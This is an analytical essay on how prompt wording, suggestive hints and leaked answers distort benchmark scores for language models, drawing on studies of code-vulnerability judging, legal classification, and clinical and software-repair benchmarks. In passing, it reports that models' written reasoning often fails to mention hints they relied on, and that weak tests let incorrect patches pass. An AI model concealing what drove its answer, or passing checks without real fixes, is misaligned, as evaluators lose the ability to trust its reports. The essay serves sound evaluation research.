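GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, with the shortest prompt, 58.5% with the second and 73.2% with the longest. The even-handed request for an explanation thus caused much of the increase, and the one-sided format can account for at most the last 15 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate went from 25.6% to 23.2% and then to 34.1%, so only the longest prompt raised it. That prompt differs from the second in both the one-sided explanation and the fix, and the experiment can't separate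 their effects.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) argues that models misjudge code because being asked to explain and fix it biases them towards assuming defects. It proposes two prompts that don't ask for a fix. In one, the model lists what the requirement obliges the program to do, checks the code against each obligation, and then gives a verdict. A tester who also wants to measure repair can ask for the fix in a separate prompt after recording the verdict.

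The reply format from Shahriar and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it requires the short explanation whatever the verdict and allows "null" in place of a line number. A tester who wants to show complete sample replies should include one for each label.

### Yes/no, reversed and two-sided questions

Early studies of vulnerability detection often asked models a yes/no question. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) a function and asked, "Is the following program buggy?" They suspected that the word "buggy" might influence the reply, so they also asked the reversed question, "Is the following program correct?"

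Rewording the question nearly reversed the model's verdicts on the C/C++ functions. When asked whether the code was buggy, the model flagged more than 98% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 2 of the 922 sound ones. When asked whether the code was correct, it flagged 138 of the 1,015 vulnerable functions and cleared 784 of the sound ones. Accuracy was close to chance both times, at 52.2% and 47.6%.

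Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model guessed from the keyword. But a model that tends to say "yes" would produce the same pattern, because "yes" means "buggy" in one question and "correct" in the other. Reversing the question also changes the task slightly, since a program can have a bug that isn't a security risk.

A two-sided question avoids this problem by naming both labels. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) uses the basic prompt "Is the example vulnerable or non-vulnerable?" A variant adds a weakness type, for example "to CWE-190: Integer Overflow or Wraparound". This gives the model a hint about what to look for, but it also makes the "non-vulnerable" label more accurate. A patch removes one known weakness and may leave others, so the tester can only say that the patched code is free of the named one.

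### Five phrasings as a template

To find out how much a wording matters, a tester needs versions of the same question that differ in one respect at a time. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, built such a set to test whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements, and applied it to nine legal-text tasks in English, German and Polish. Braun illustrates the wordings with a contract clause that is valid or void, and the table adapts them to the greeting function.

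| Phrasing | Braun's question | Version for code | Reply that means "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "What kind of clause is this?" (Valid or Void) | "What kind of function is this?" (Vulnerable or Safe) | Vulnerable |
| Yes/no | "Is this clause valid?" | "Is this function vulnerable?" | Yes |
| Agreement | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Do you agree that this function is vulnerable?" | Yes |
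| Negated agreement | "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Don't you agree that this function is vulnerable?" | Unclear |
| Disagreement | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | "Do you disagree that this function is vulnerable?" | No |

The disagreement version can separate the two explanations of the 2023 result. It contains the same keyword as the agreement version, but "yes" means the opposite label. A model that follows the keyword will change its reply from "yes" to "no", while a model biased towards "yes" will still reply "yes". Braun found a bias towards "no" in English, mostly regardless of which label "no" stood for.

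The template needs some changes before reuse. Braun tried only one wording per phrasing and kept the label order fixed in the neutral version, which leaves out step 4. Some of the neutral prompts are also flawed. In one, the question is what a clause says a party "shall not do" about the fact that an agreement exists, which presupposes a prohibition. Another only changes the allowed answers of the yes/no question to "Restricted" and "Unrestricted".

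Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, went further and varied which label the question names. For a legal query about the courts, they asked "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", then asked the same pair about a wrong category. Applied to the flawed greeting function, this gives four questions:

- "Is this function vulnerable?" (yes)
- "This function is not vulnerable, correct?" (no)
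- "Is this function safe?" (no)
- "This function is not safe, correct?" (yes)

A model that always says "yes" gets two of the four right, as does one that always endorses the label named in the question, so neither does better than chance on the full set.

### Choices that stay arguable

Kim and colleagues argue that a yes/no question can't be neutral because it has to name one of the options. Their multiple-choice results suggest that naming an option affects accuracy. Nine open models answered 55 to 62% of the neutral questions correctly, and 70 to 90% when the question named the correct option. When it named a wrong option, they scored 48 to 62%, and seven did worse than on the neutral version.

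They had no neutral version for tasks with two labels, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. But Braun offered "Hearsay" and "Other Statement" as the answers to a hearsay task from the same legal benchmark, so the obstacle is the yes/no format rather than the number of labels. A yes/no question still makes sense for testing how a model serves people who ask "Is this code vulnerable?", but the result then applies to that wording.

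Definitions can also favour a label. The rewritten prompt defines the two labels in almost the same words, but one bad input proves a function vulnerable, while proving it safe means ruling out every input. Rewording can't remove this imbalance because it comes from the concepts themselves. Other imbalances are avoidable. The ten-word limit in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* keeps the rules for "yes" and "no" about equally long, but the same instructions also require five keywords for the target category and none for its opposite.

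Models may also rely on what a label's name suggests instead of its definition, according to evidence cited in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines the written rules for labelling texts. A tester can check this by swapping the definitions between labels and seeing whether the model follows the names or the definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that earlier work found such swaps can change performance substantially. *When F1 Is Not Enough* adds that a disagreement with the tester's label may come from an unclear definition or a wrong label rather than a mistake by the model. A tester who revises unclear definitions should use items outside the test, or the definitions may end up fitted to the test's answers.

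The last choice is whether to add an option such as "none of these". SAFE and VULNERABLE cover every case, so a third label would only let the model decline to decide. Declining would be reasonable for the greeting function if the prompt did not say who controls the name. The tester would then have to decide how to score that reply, and could not compare the results with those of a two-label test.

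If the labels don't cover every case, as with a list of weakness types, leaving out a "none of these" option implies that one of the listed types is present. Adding the option changes the task, because the model must now judge both whether any type fits and which fits best. The test then needs items for which "none of these" is correct, or choosing it can only lose points. A related difficulty arises in one of Braun's tasks, where the model has to label a sentence "Definition" or "Other", so even the neutral question names only one real category. Where the alternative has its own name, as with "Cap" and "Uncapped" in Braun's task on liability clauses, the prompt can use that name instead of "Other".

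## How do scores change when the instruction stops naming the answer?

Removing the slant from an instruction mostly changes how often a model gives the positive answer. Whether the score rises or falls then depends on what share of the items are positive. In the C/C++ test by Shahriar and colleagues, asking models to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines" raised average recall across eight models by 16.1 percentage points compared with the neutral instruction, but in seven of them it raised the false positive rate by even more. Switching to the neutral instruction would therefore lower the average score by 16 points on a test of only flawed code, but slightly raise those seven models' scores on a balanced set.

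### Recall and false alarms move together

The same experiment also tested the neutral instruction with one extra sentence in front of it. The table gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy follows from the two rates because half the snippets are flawed.

| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction alone | 91.26% | 90.80% | 50.2% |
| Neutral, code credited to a principal security engineer | 83.91% | 83.45% | 50.2% |
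| Neutral, code credited to a new junior developer | 96.55% | 96.08% | 50.2% |
| Neutral, after a sentence on the benefits of recognising safe code | 54.02% | 56.55% | 48.7% |
| Neutral, after a sentence on the damage from missed flaws | 90.32% | 87.13% | 51.6% |
| Neutral, code "marked SAFE" by a scanner | 81.71% | 80.51% | 50.6% |
| Neutral, code "marked VULNERABLE" by a scanner | 90.95% | 89.79% | 50.6% |
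| "Verify that the code follows" guidelines | 81.80% | 88.51% | 46.6% |
| "Identify potential violations" of guidelines | 96.77% | 99.08% | 48.8% |

Shahriar and colleagues call the condition with the principal engineer "High Halo", after the halo effect, the human tendency to let one good impression influence unrelated judgements. The added sentence describes the author as a former member of Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team, while the task stays the same. Recall and the false positive rate both dropped by 7.35 points, so accuracy didn't change. The model only became less likely to answer "vulnerable", though the drop in recall alone would suggest that it had become worse at finding flaws.

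Llama 3.3's recall varied much more, from 10.6% to 85.3% across the neutral prompt and twelve variants, while its accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 52.7%. Recall was lowest when the prompt included the sentence about recognising safe code. A test using only flawed code would make the model look like a useless detector under some prompts and a good one under others.

Across all eight models and all the wordings, each extra point of recall came with 0.99 extra points of false positives. This is partly because the test is difficult. A model that can't tell a flawed function from its patched counterpart will flag both about equally often, however willing it is to flag code, so the two rates have to move together. None of the models did much better than chance, so the experiment can't show how wording affects a model that can tell the two apart.

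A higher detection count doesn't necessarily mean that a model has identified more real flaws. GPT 5.2 was more likely than usual to flag code when the prompt named an expert as its author. It flagged nine flawed snippets that it had passed under both the neutral prompt and the one naming a junior developer. Recall counts all nine as successes, although the model identified the real flaw in only two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five.

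Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the models use the added context as a shortcut, because a closer look at sound code should not produce more false alarms. That conclusion is too strong for sentences that carry real information. In ordinary practice, a function that a scanner has flagged is more likely to be flawed, so a sensible reviewer who can't decide from the code would lean towards "vulnerable" whether or not the function is sound. The conclusion is safer for the sentence about recognising safe code, which cut recall by 25.4 points on average even though it contains nothing about the snippet.

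Stating the answer in the prompt can lower the score. When the prompt claimed that a scanner had marked the code VULNERABLE, which was correct for every flawed snippet, Mistral Small 3's recall fell from 81.6% to 75.6% and GPT 5.2's fell by 9 points. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a prompt is free of leaks.

Changing the author shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's state to detect, such as a division by zero, but by only 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. Wording seems to matter most where the code itself is least clear to the model.

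### Yes/no questions don't always favour "yes"

Braun found that, on English items, models chose a label less often when the question named it, which is the opposite of the human tendency to agree with survey statements. For example, "Is this clause valid?" would draw fewer "valid" verdicts than a neutral choice between "valid" and "void". The table shows how often each model chose the label that the question did *not* name ("void" in this example) on 3,394 English items.

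| Model | Neutral choice | Yes/no question (reply "no") | Disagreement question (reply "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

Answers to the disagreement question ("Do you disagree that this clause is valid?") don't support the general bias towards "no" that Braun reports. A "no" to this question means "valid", but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" verdicts under the neutral wording. The correct comparison is with the "valid" verdicts, and every model answered "no" less often than it chose "valid" under the neutral wording. GPT-4o, for example, chose "valid" 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times.

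The English results all moved away from the label in the question, perhaps partly because the neutral version always put that label first.

Results in the other languages did not move in a common direction. On 755 German items, the yes/no question raised Mistral's choices of the second label from 163 to 522 but cut GPT-4o's from 623 to 472. Polish results were similarly mixed.

Whether such a shift helps accuracy depends on the errors the model was already making. On one contract task, Mistral had wrongly given the positive label to 40 items, or 48%, so a push towards the negative label improved its accuracy. On another task, Llama 3.3 70B had made only nine such errors, about 2%, and the same push lowered its accuracy.

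Kim and colleagues found the opposite bias. Most of their nine models answered yes/no questions more accurately when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Their questions included slanted reasons and tags such as "correct?", so this doesn't directly contradict Braun's English results. But it does mean testers can't adjust a yes/no score for bias by subtracting a standard amount. They have to measure the direction of the bias with the same model, language and wording.

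*More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the wording of a problem pushed errors in a consistent direction even in simple arithmetic comparisons, where the correct answer is always "more", "less" or "equal".

### When a longer instruction makes the task clearer

Some rewrites raise the score because they make the task clearer to the model. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a text expresses one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness or agreeableness. The models had to reply 1 for present or 0 for absent. The simple prompt only named the trait, while the enriched prompt added a description, typical characteristics and lists of adjectives. Four small open models received both prompts, and GPT-4 received only a simple one.

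The enriched prompt made many more replies usable. Microsoft's Phi-3 failed to give a valid digit for 80% to 85% of the 2,467 essays in one dataset, depending on the trait, when it was given the simple prompt, but it gave one every time with the enriched prompt. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1, which gave invalid replies on Reddit posts more often with the enriched prompt.

The same prompt also made the models answer "present" more often. They almost always recognised more of the texts that had the trait and fewer of those that lacked it, while accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. The models probably shifted because the template lists characteristics that should lead to a 1 but has no matching list for 0, although it gives adjectives for both. The shift helped in a few cases. For example, Mistral had leaned heavily towards "absent" when judging agreeableness in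 Facebook posts, and the enriched prompt brought it close to balance.

It is hard to tell how much the models' judgement improved, because Di Cursi and colleagues discarded invalid replies before calculating the results. For Phi-3 on the essays, the result for the simple prompt therefore covers less than a fifth of the texts, which may not be typical, while the result for the enriched prompt covers all of them. A fairer comparison would use only texts with a valid reply under both prompts and report the share of invalid replies separately.

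The multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues show a similarly puzzling pattern. Their models were right 28 to 61% of the time when the question named a wrong option without giving a reason, and 55 to 62% of the time when the question was neutral and no reason was given. When the neutral question came with a reason in favour of a wrong option, they were right 67 to 85% of the time, even though an argument for the wrong answer shouldn't help. The argument may have drawn the models' attention to relevant facts in the case, or the longer question may have been easier to follow. Either way, accuracy on the bare neutral question seems to understate what these models can do, and some of the apparent benefit of slanted prompts may come from the extra material in them.

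### Hints that name an option

Experiments with hints measure the effect of leaking the answer outright. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 14% with a wrong one. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 82%, 99% and 58%. The correct hint removed the 14-point gap between the models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it raised the 8B model's score from 36% to 100%.

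These numbers also test an assumption behind the earlier formula for measured accuracy, a + q·f·(1 − a), namely that a model is equally likely to follow a cue whether or not it knows the answer. If every item has a wrong hint, the formula predicts a score of a·(1 − f). For the 70B model this gives

0.58 = 0.82 × (1 − f), so f ≈ 0.29

With the same f, a correct hint on every item should produce a score of

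0.82 + 0.29 × 0.18 ≈ 0.87

The actual score was 0.99. The model must have followed hints far more often on questions it couldn't answer, which are the questions where a leaked answer adds points. An estimate based on wrong hints would therefore have put the inflation at 5 points instead of the actual 17.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used only wrong hints, because a model that answers correctly after a correct hint may have either known the answer or followed the hint. A switch to a wrong option is much better evidence that the model followed the hint, provided the tester also knows what it would have answered without one. But a tester who wants to know how much a real leak inflated a score needs correct hints as well, or a version of the test without the leak.

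Newer models still follow hints, though to different degrees. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested six kinds of hint on twelve models that reason at length before answering. On average, hints moved answers to the suggested option in 20.2% of cases for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Appeals to the user's opinion were among the most effective hints, while arranging the correct options in a visible pattern was the least effective.

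*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that correct hints raised accuracy most where the model did badly without them, as the factor (1 − a) predicts. Gemini reacted more strongly than GPT-4o to both correct and wrong hints. When the hint simply gave the answer, the models' written reasoning often mentioned it less than 10% of the time, even though accuracy went up. Reading the reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a model used a leak.

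### Telling the effects apart

A rewrite can change accuracy by adding or removing information about the item, by shifting the model's threshold for saying "yes", or by making the task clearer. One accuracy figure mixes all of these. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, isolate the threshold with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It needs only the recall H and the false positive rate FA:

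d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates positive from negative items. The criterion c measures its bias toward answering "no", so a negative value means the model favors "yes". For Llama 4 Maverick, crediting the code to the expert moves c from −1.34 to −0.98, while d′ stays near zero (0.03 before, 0.02 after).

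A shift in threshold alone can greatly change the accuracy of a more skilful model. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, a model has a recall of 84%, a false positive rate of 16% and an accuracy of 84% on a balanced set. If c rises to 1 and d′ stays the same, recall falls to 50%, the false positive rate to 2% and accuracy to 74%. Sensitivity can also change while accuracy stays the same. In the earlier worked example, d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.28 although accuracy is 70% under both instructions.

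Dong and colleagues report two models with similar accuracy but opposite behaviour. On a test of when to call an external tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most items, including many that didn't need it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how cleanly sensitivity and the criterion separate in language models. The models had to decide whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left it unchanged in the rest, where the models gave nearly every text the same answer. The average shift was 1.19. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. Reversing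 the order of the two options also mainly affected the criterion.

An ideal judge would use a stated share. Raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Five of the six models that had undergone post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, shifted their odds by more than a factor of 16, and all six raw models shifted theirs by less. A test that states how many items are flawed therefore also measures how each model responds to that number.

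When a model gives almost every item the same answer, recall and the false positive rate are both close to 0% or both close to 100%, and d′ becomes unreliable. To avoid this, Laubrock calculated d′ from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answer words, which still differ between texts even when the final answer is the same.

The criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether using it was a mistake. They treat the threshold as t + b in the original question and t − b in the reversed one, where t is caution about acting and b is the preference for the word "no". Half the sum of the two thresholds gives t, and half their difference gives b. In four of sixteen models, nearly all of the apparent caution was a preference for "no". The other twelve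 remained cautious after this correction.

Their items also come in matched sets, like flawed functions and their patched versions. A humidifier is right for a very dry room but wrong for a dangerously wet one, so the same knowledge leads to opposite answers.

Extra information and a clearer task both tend to raise d′, so the tester needs a further comparison to tell them apart. If adding the same sentence to every item raises d′, the model has understood the task better or learned something general about the subject. If the added text differs between items, the tester can compare d′ with the correct text, with a misleading version and with no text.

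| Effect | Typical sign | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the item | d′ rises with the correct text and falls with a misleading version | Correct text, misleading text and no text |
| Shift in threshold | Recall and false positive rate rise or fall together, d′ barely changes | Matched positive and negative items, with the question also reversed |
| Clearer task | Fewer invalid replies, or a higher d′ from text that is the same for every item | Same items, with only the constant text changed and invalid replies counted separately |

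A prompt can help a model without giving it the verdict. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found in *Unknown Unknowns* that language models acting as judges detected hidden behaviour better when the prompt described the kind of behaviour to look for.

Without a no-text condition, the harm from wrong hints can look like a benefit from correct ones. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gave models hints about the roles of objects in a picture, some correct and some with the roles swapped. Qwen3 scored 4.95 points higher with correct hints than with swapped ones, but the difference came from the harm done by the swapped hints. Compared with no hint, its accuracy fell by 0.72 points with correct hints and 5.66 with swapped ones. A model from NVIDIA did gain from hints, but it also gave fewer badly formatted answers with them, so better judgement can't explain the whole gain.

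## Does deleting the answer from the case text make the test fair?

Zhu and colleagues found that language models still did better with hospital summaries than with accounts from the patient's arrival after diagnostic terms were deleted.

### Four accounts of the same patients

The HindAudit study uses 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from one US medical centre. For 1,053 of the test cases, the researchers could build four texts about the same admission. Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Phi-4) read one text at a time, and an answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right diagnosis group first out of 50. Random guessing would score 2%.

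| Text | Source | Mean accuracy | With diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | The reason for the visit, in a few words | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Arrival account | The triage nurse's record, plus allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark summary | A language model's summary of the hospital record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | The patient's history as told in the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

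The benchmark summaries were written under an instruction to include only what was known before the patient reached hospital, with no hint of a diagnosis. A language model then filtered out the 34.6% it classified as stating the diagnosis outright. Even so, 46.9% of the remaining summaries contained a diagnosis word.

Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score by 3.6 to 5.1 points. The discharge histories kept their lead over the arrival accounts, as did the summaries (19.8 points before the deletion and 20.3 after). The terms helped about as much in the arrival accounts as in the later texts, partly because many patients arrive with an illness they already know about. A note of earlier heart failure is fair evidence, but deletion removes it along with the leaked answers.

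To find out which words mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the summaries, then retrained it with one class of words deleted at a time. Deleting any one class, whether diagnosis terms or words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay or earlier history, changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. With all five classes deleted, the classifier still reached 49.9%, compared with 35.8% for one given only the chief complaint. Some of the words it relied on were diagnosis names that weren't on the deletion list, such as "dvt" for a clot in a deep vein. Others were typical symptoms, such as "flatus" in cases of blocked bowel, where patients often stop passing wind. A longer list would remove the abbreviations, but removing the symptoms as well would delete the evidence for the diagnosis.

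To test whether the gap arose because the summaries are in flowing prose, unlike the arrival accounts, Zhu and colleagues had the same model rewrite the arrival accounts as prose. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The rewriting also increased the number of accounts containing diagnosis terms from 450 to 531 of 1,635. The model had not seen the final diagnosis, so it presumably inferred some terms from the symptoms or spelled out abbreviations.

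The gap also appeared in 1,091 patients whom Zhu and colleagues had kept out of the first analysis. They had decided beforehand that both leads must be at least 5 points, and the leads were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The size of the gap, however, depends on how the prompt is worded. With a different wording, Qwen2.5-14B's lead shrank from 20.7 points to 7.1 on discharge histories and from 14.9 to 10.0 on summaries.

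### How much of the gap is hindsight?

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented patient. On arrival, the record shows a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary written after her stay also mentions two days of black stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. The summary doesn't name the bleeding, so a filter that searches for diagnosis names would let it through. But an emergency doctor could have learned both facts within minutes by asking her.

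The gap therefore reflects both hindsight and information that patients gave on arrival but the arrival accounts lack. Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate the two because MIMIC-IV doesn't contain the notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the missing bedside information can only have widened it. The arrival accounts also lack the patient's social history and a checked list of current medicines, both of which a doctor might have had.

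This reasoning assumes that the arrival accounts contain no hindsight, which isn't quite certain because their sections on past illnesses come from the discharge summary. Any hindsight in those sections would make the gap too small. The effect is probably minor, because the models did no better with these sections than with sex and chief complaint alone.

Differences between diagnoses don't show whether hindsight explains the summaries' advantage either. The summaries helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points) and abdominal hernia (45 points). They gave no advantage for headache or nausea, where the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis. Hindsight would produce this pattern, because a writer who has seen the scan knows which symptoms mattered, but a careful bedside interview would produce it too.

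### When the mask becomes a clue

Testers who mask a diagnosis often replace its name with a placeholder. In the HindAudit classifier experiments, this made the summaries easier to classify than leaving the names in.

| Classifier's accuracy | Names left in | Names deleted | Names replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark summaries | 0.491 | 0.495 | 0.525 |
| Discharge histories | 0.559 | 0.558 | 0.574 |

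The likely reason is that the placeholders show where and how often the text named a diagnosis, which varies by illness. Suppose a test has two equally common diagnoses, and the summaries contain a diagnosis name in 60% of cases of the first and 20% of cases of the second. A classifier that answers "first" whenever it finds a placeholder, and "second" otherwise, is right on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 70% overall, without using any other word. Deleting the names instead would lower its accuracy to 50%, provided the broken sentences don't show where the names were.

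Placeholders made little difference to the language models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the summaries led by 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. The language models were given no solved cases, so they could not learn what a placeholder tends to mean, whereas the classifier had been trained on many masked summaries with known diagnoses. Masked worked examples in a prompt might let a language model learn this too. Deletion avoids the risk with no extra work, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it.

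They also report a mistake that nearly hid the effect of the summaries. Their planned test compared the average probability that two classifiers gave to the correct diagnosis, one reading summaries and the other reading chief complaints. The test showed almost no difference, although the summary classifier was right 13.4 points more often. That classifier was less confident, so its probabilities stayed low even when its top choice was correct.

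### Inflated scores, nearly the same ranking

A benchmark may still rank models correctly even if its scores are too high. Zhu and colleagues tested this with six models acting as agents. The models could order up to eight examinations and received the real results before choosing a diagnosis. They averaged 30.7% with the arrival accounts, 37.9% with the summaries and 43.2% with the discharge histories. The summaries and discharge histories led the arrival accounts by less than before, presumably because the examinations supplied some of the same information.

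Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B changed places. Phi-4 scored higher on the arrival accounts and lower on the other two texts. The ranking was stable partly because the chosen models were far apart, with scores from 22.5% to 38.7% on the arrival accounts. The summaries raised each model's score by 4.9 to 8.6 points, and these gains were too similar to reorder models that far apart. Among models of similar strength, the same differences in gain could decide the order.

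Benchmark builders have paid more attention to another way the diagnosis can reach an agent. If the agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator model invents the result, and that model often has the full case file, including the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues ran simulators with and without the line that states the diagnosis. Classifiers trained on real laboratory results scored at most 1.4 points higher at identifying the diagnosis from the invented results when the simulator had that line.

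The rest of the file may matter more than the answer. In an exploratory analysis of eight illnesses usually diagnosed with blood and urine tests, one agent's top five diagnoses included the right one 9.1 percentage points more often when the simulator had the full file than when it had only the patient's sex and chief complaint.

### Removing the name and removing the evidence

Deleting the name of the diagnosis can reduce a model's performance far more than it did in the emergency cases. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 on 40 rare cases from published reports. Doctors prepared five versions of each case, first removing only the name of the diagnosis, then the strongest clue, then the two strongest clues, and finally removing or generalising most of the telling details.

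| Version | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most telling details removed | 32.5% | 22.5% |

M. and colleagues report accuracy only for the first and last versions. The other figures can be calculated from their breakdown of each model's failures, because only one set of whole-number counts fits the totals and percentages.

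Their main result for GPT-4o-mini is the fall from 95.0% to 32.5%, which they attribute to the scarcity of information. But removing only the answer's name from the case accounts for 30 of those 62.5 points, and this part of the drop shows how much the model relied on a stated answer. The remaining 32.5 points came from removing evidence, so they don't measure a leak. Doctors would also do worse without the decisive finding, and it is hard to say how much of this second drop is a weakness of the model unless we have doctors' scores on the same masked cases.

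Several differences could explain why including the name raised scores by 30 points here and only about 4 in the emergency summaries. The diseases here are rare, and the models had to name them without a list to choose from. The full reports also state the diagnosis, whereas emergency summaries that stated it had been filtered out. The sample is also small. With 40 cases, a score of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 78%.

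Removing the name left information from after the diagnosis in these cases. In one, about a newborn with pyloric atresia (a blocked outlet of the stomach), the text evidently still included later events, because both models mention findings from the operation in their replies to the version without the name, and HuatuoGPT-o1 also describes a year of follow-up. Both models still wrongly diagnosed a blockage slightly further down, so having later information in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit from it.

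### Masking every number in a court case

Legal texts often cite the answer by number. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) predicted which laws apply to a case from a description of its facts. They used more than 66,000 Indian cases with 100 possible sections of the penal code, and 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights with 10 possible articles of its convention. In both collections, they found descriptions that cite the provisions to be predicted. One Indian case mentions a police report under sections 498A, 506B and 324, so a model could get two of the three correct answers (406, 498A and 324) by copying.

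Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the case descriptions with a fixed character, including dates and sums of money. They argue that courts cite sections in so many ways that a narrower rule would miss some, and that dates and sums seldom matter for this task. The argument that little is lost is weaker for human rights cases. One of their examples describes six men sharing a cell of 8.7 square metres, and the cell's size bears directly on whether the treatment was inhuman.

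The mask can also fail to hide the answer. One European case mentions "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". A reader can identify the article without its number, because its title is "Prohibition of discrimination". The phrase is especially helpful to the language models in this study. Their prompts contained the text of an article and asked whether it applied to the case, so a model could match the phrase to the title without knowing any article numbers. A mask that covers only digits also leaves the "A" in "498A", which narrows the options because few sections have a letter.

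The placeholder problem could apply here too, though perhaps less strongly than in the hospital summaries. Most of the placeholders replace dates, sums and other numbers unrelated to the answer, so counting them reveals less. But the word "Section" before a placeholder still shows that the text cited a law, and a row of placeholders after it shows that the text cited several. The main model in the study was trained on tens of thousands of masked Indian cases, so it could have learned such patterns. The language models were not trained on masked cases, but they judged only the three or five provisions that the main model ranked highest, so anything it learned from the placeholders could also affect their results.

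### Asking a model to find the leak

A language model can look for leaks that a fixed rule would miss. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) tested models on 188 difficult lung cases that unfold in three stages. Before the first stage, a model checks whether the patient's initial presentation states the final diagnosis. If it does, the model returns the leaked phrase and the system deletes it without leaving a placeholder. The problem from the hospital summaries therefore shouldn't arise unless the damaged sentence itself shows that something is missing.

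The check is flexible, but it looks only for an explicit statement of the diagnosis, and its reply format has room for only one phrase. If the presentation names the disease twice in different words, the second mention may remain. The text may also still name a drug that doctors prescribe for only one illness, which could reveal the diagnosis. HindAudit's filter also relied on a language model, and nearly half of the summaries it passed still contained a diagnosis word, although some of those words may have been a legitimate part of the patient's history.

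Presenting each case in stages probably protects the test more than deleting the answer does. The model receives examination results only after it has proposed its first diagnoses, and later evidence only after it has revised them. The people who built the cases also checked each stage for statements made in retrospect, and revised or excluded cases whose leaks they couldn't avoid.

Cao and Chen also ran the models with specialists' notes in place of the models' own intermediate work. Working from text alone, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 30% with its own notes, 36% with a specialist's first list of possible diagnoses and tests, and 88% when it also received the specialist's revised list and further tests. The 88% is meant as an upper limit and does not measure unaided diagnosis, because a specialist's revised list may well contain the right answer even when the patient's initial presentation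 does not.

### Bug reports that contain the fix

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problem reports from Python projects. The best-known correction for leaked answers in software repair is *SWE-Bench+* (2024), which lowered the score of SWE-Agent with GPT-4 from 12.47% to 3.97%. That system was at the top of the leaderboard at the time but is now far out of date.

Leaks account for less than half of that drop. The original score corresponds to 286 solved problems and the corrected one to 91. The 195 that disappeared fall into three groups:

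| Reason for removal | Problems | Share of all 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
| The report or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 3.6 points |
| The patch was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but weak tests let it pass | 78 | 3.4 points |
| The logs did not confirm that all tests had passed | 35 | 1.5 points |

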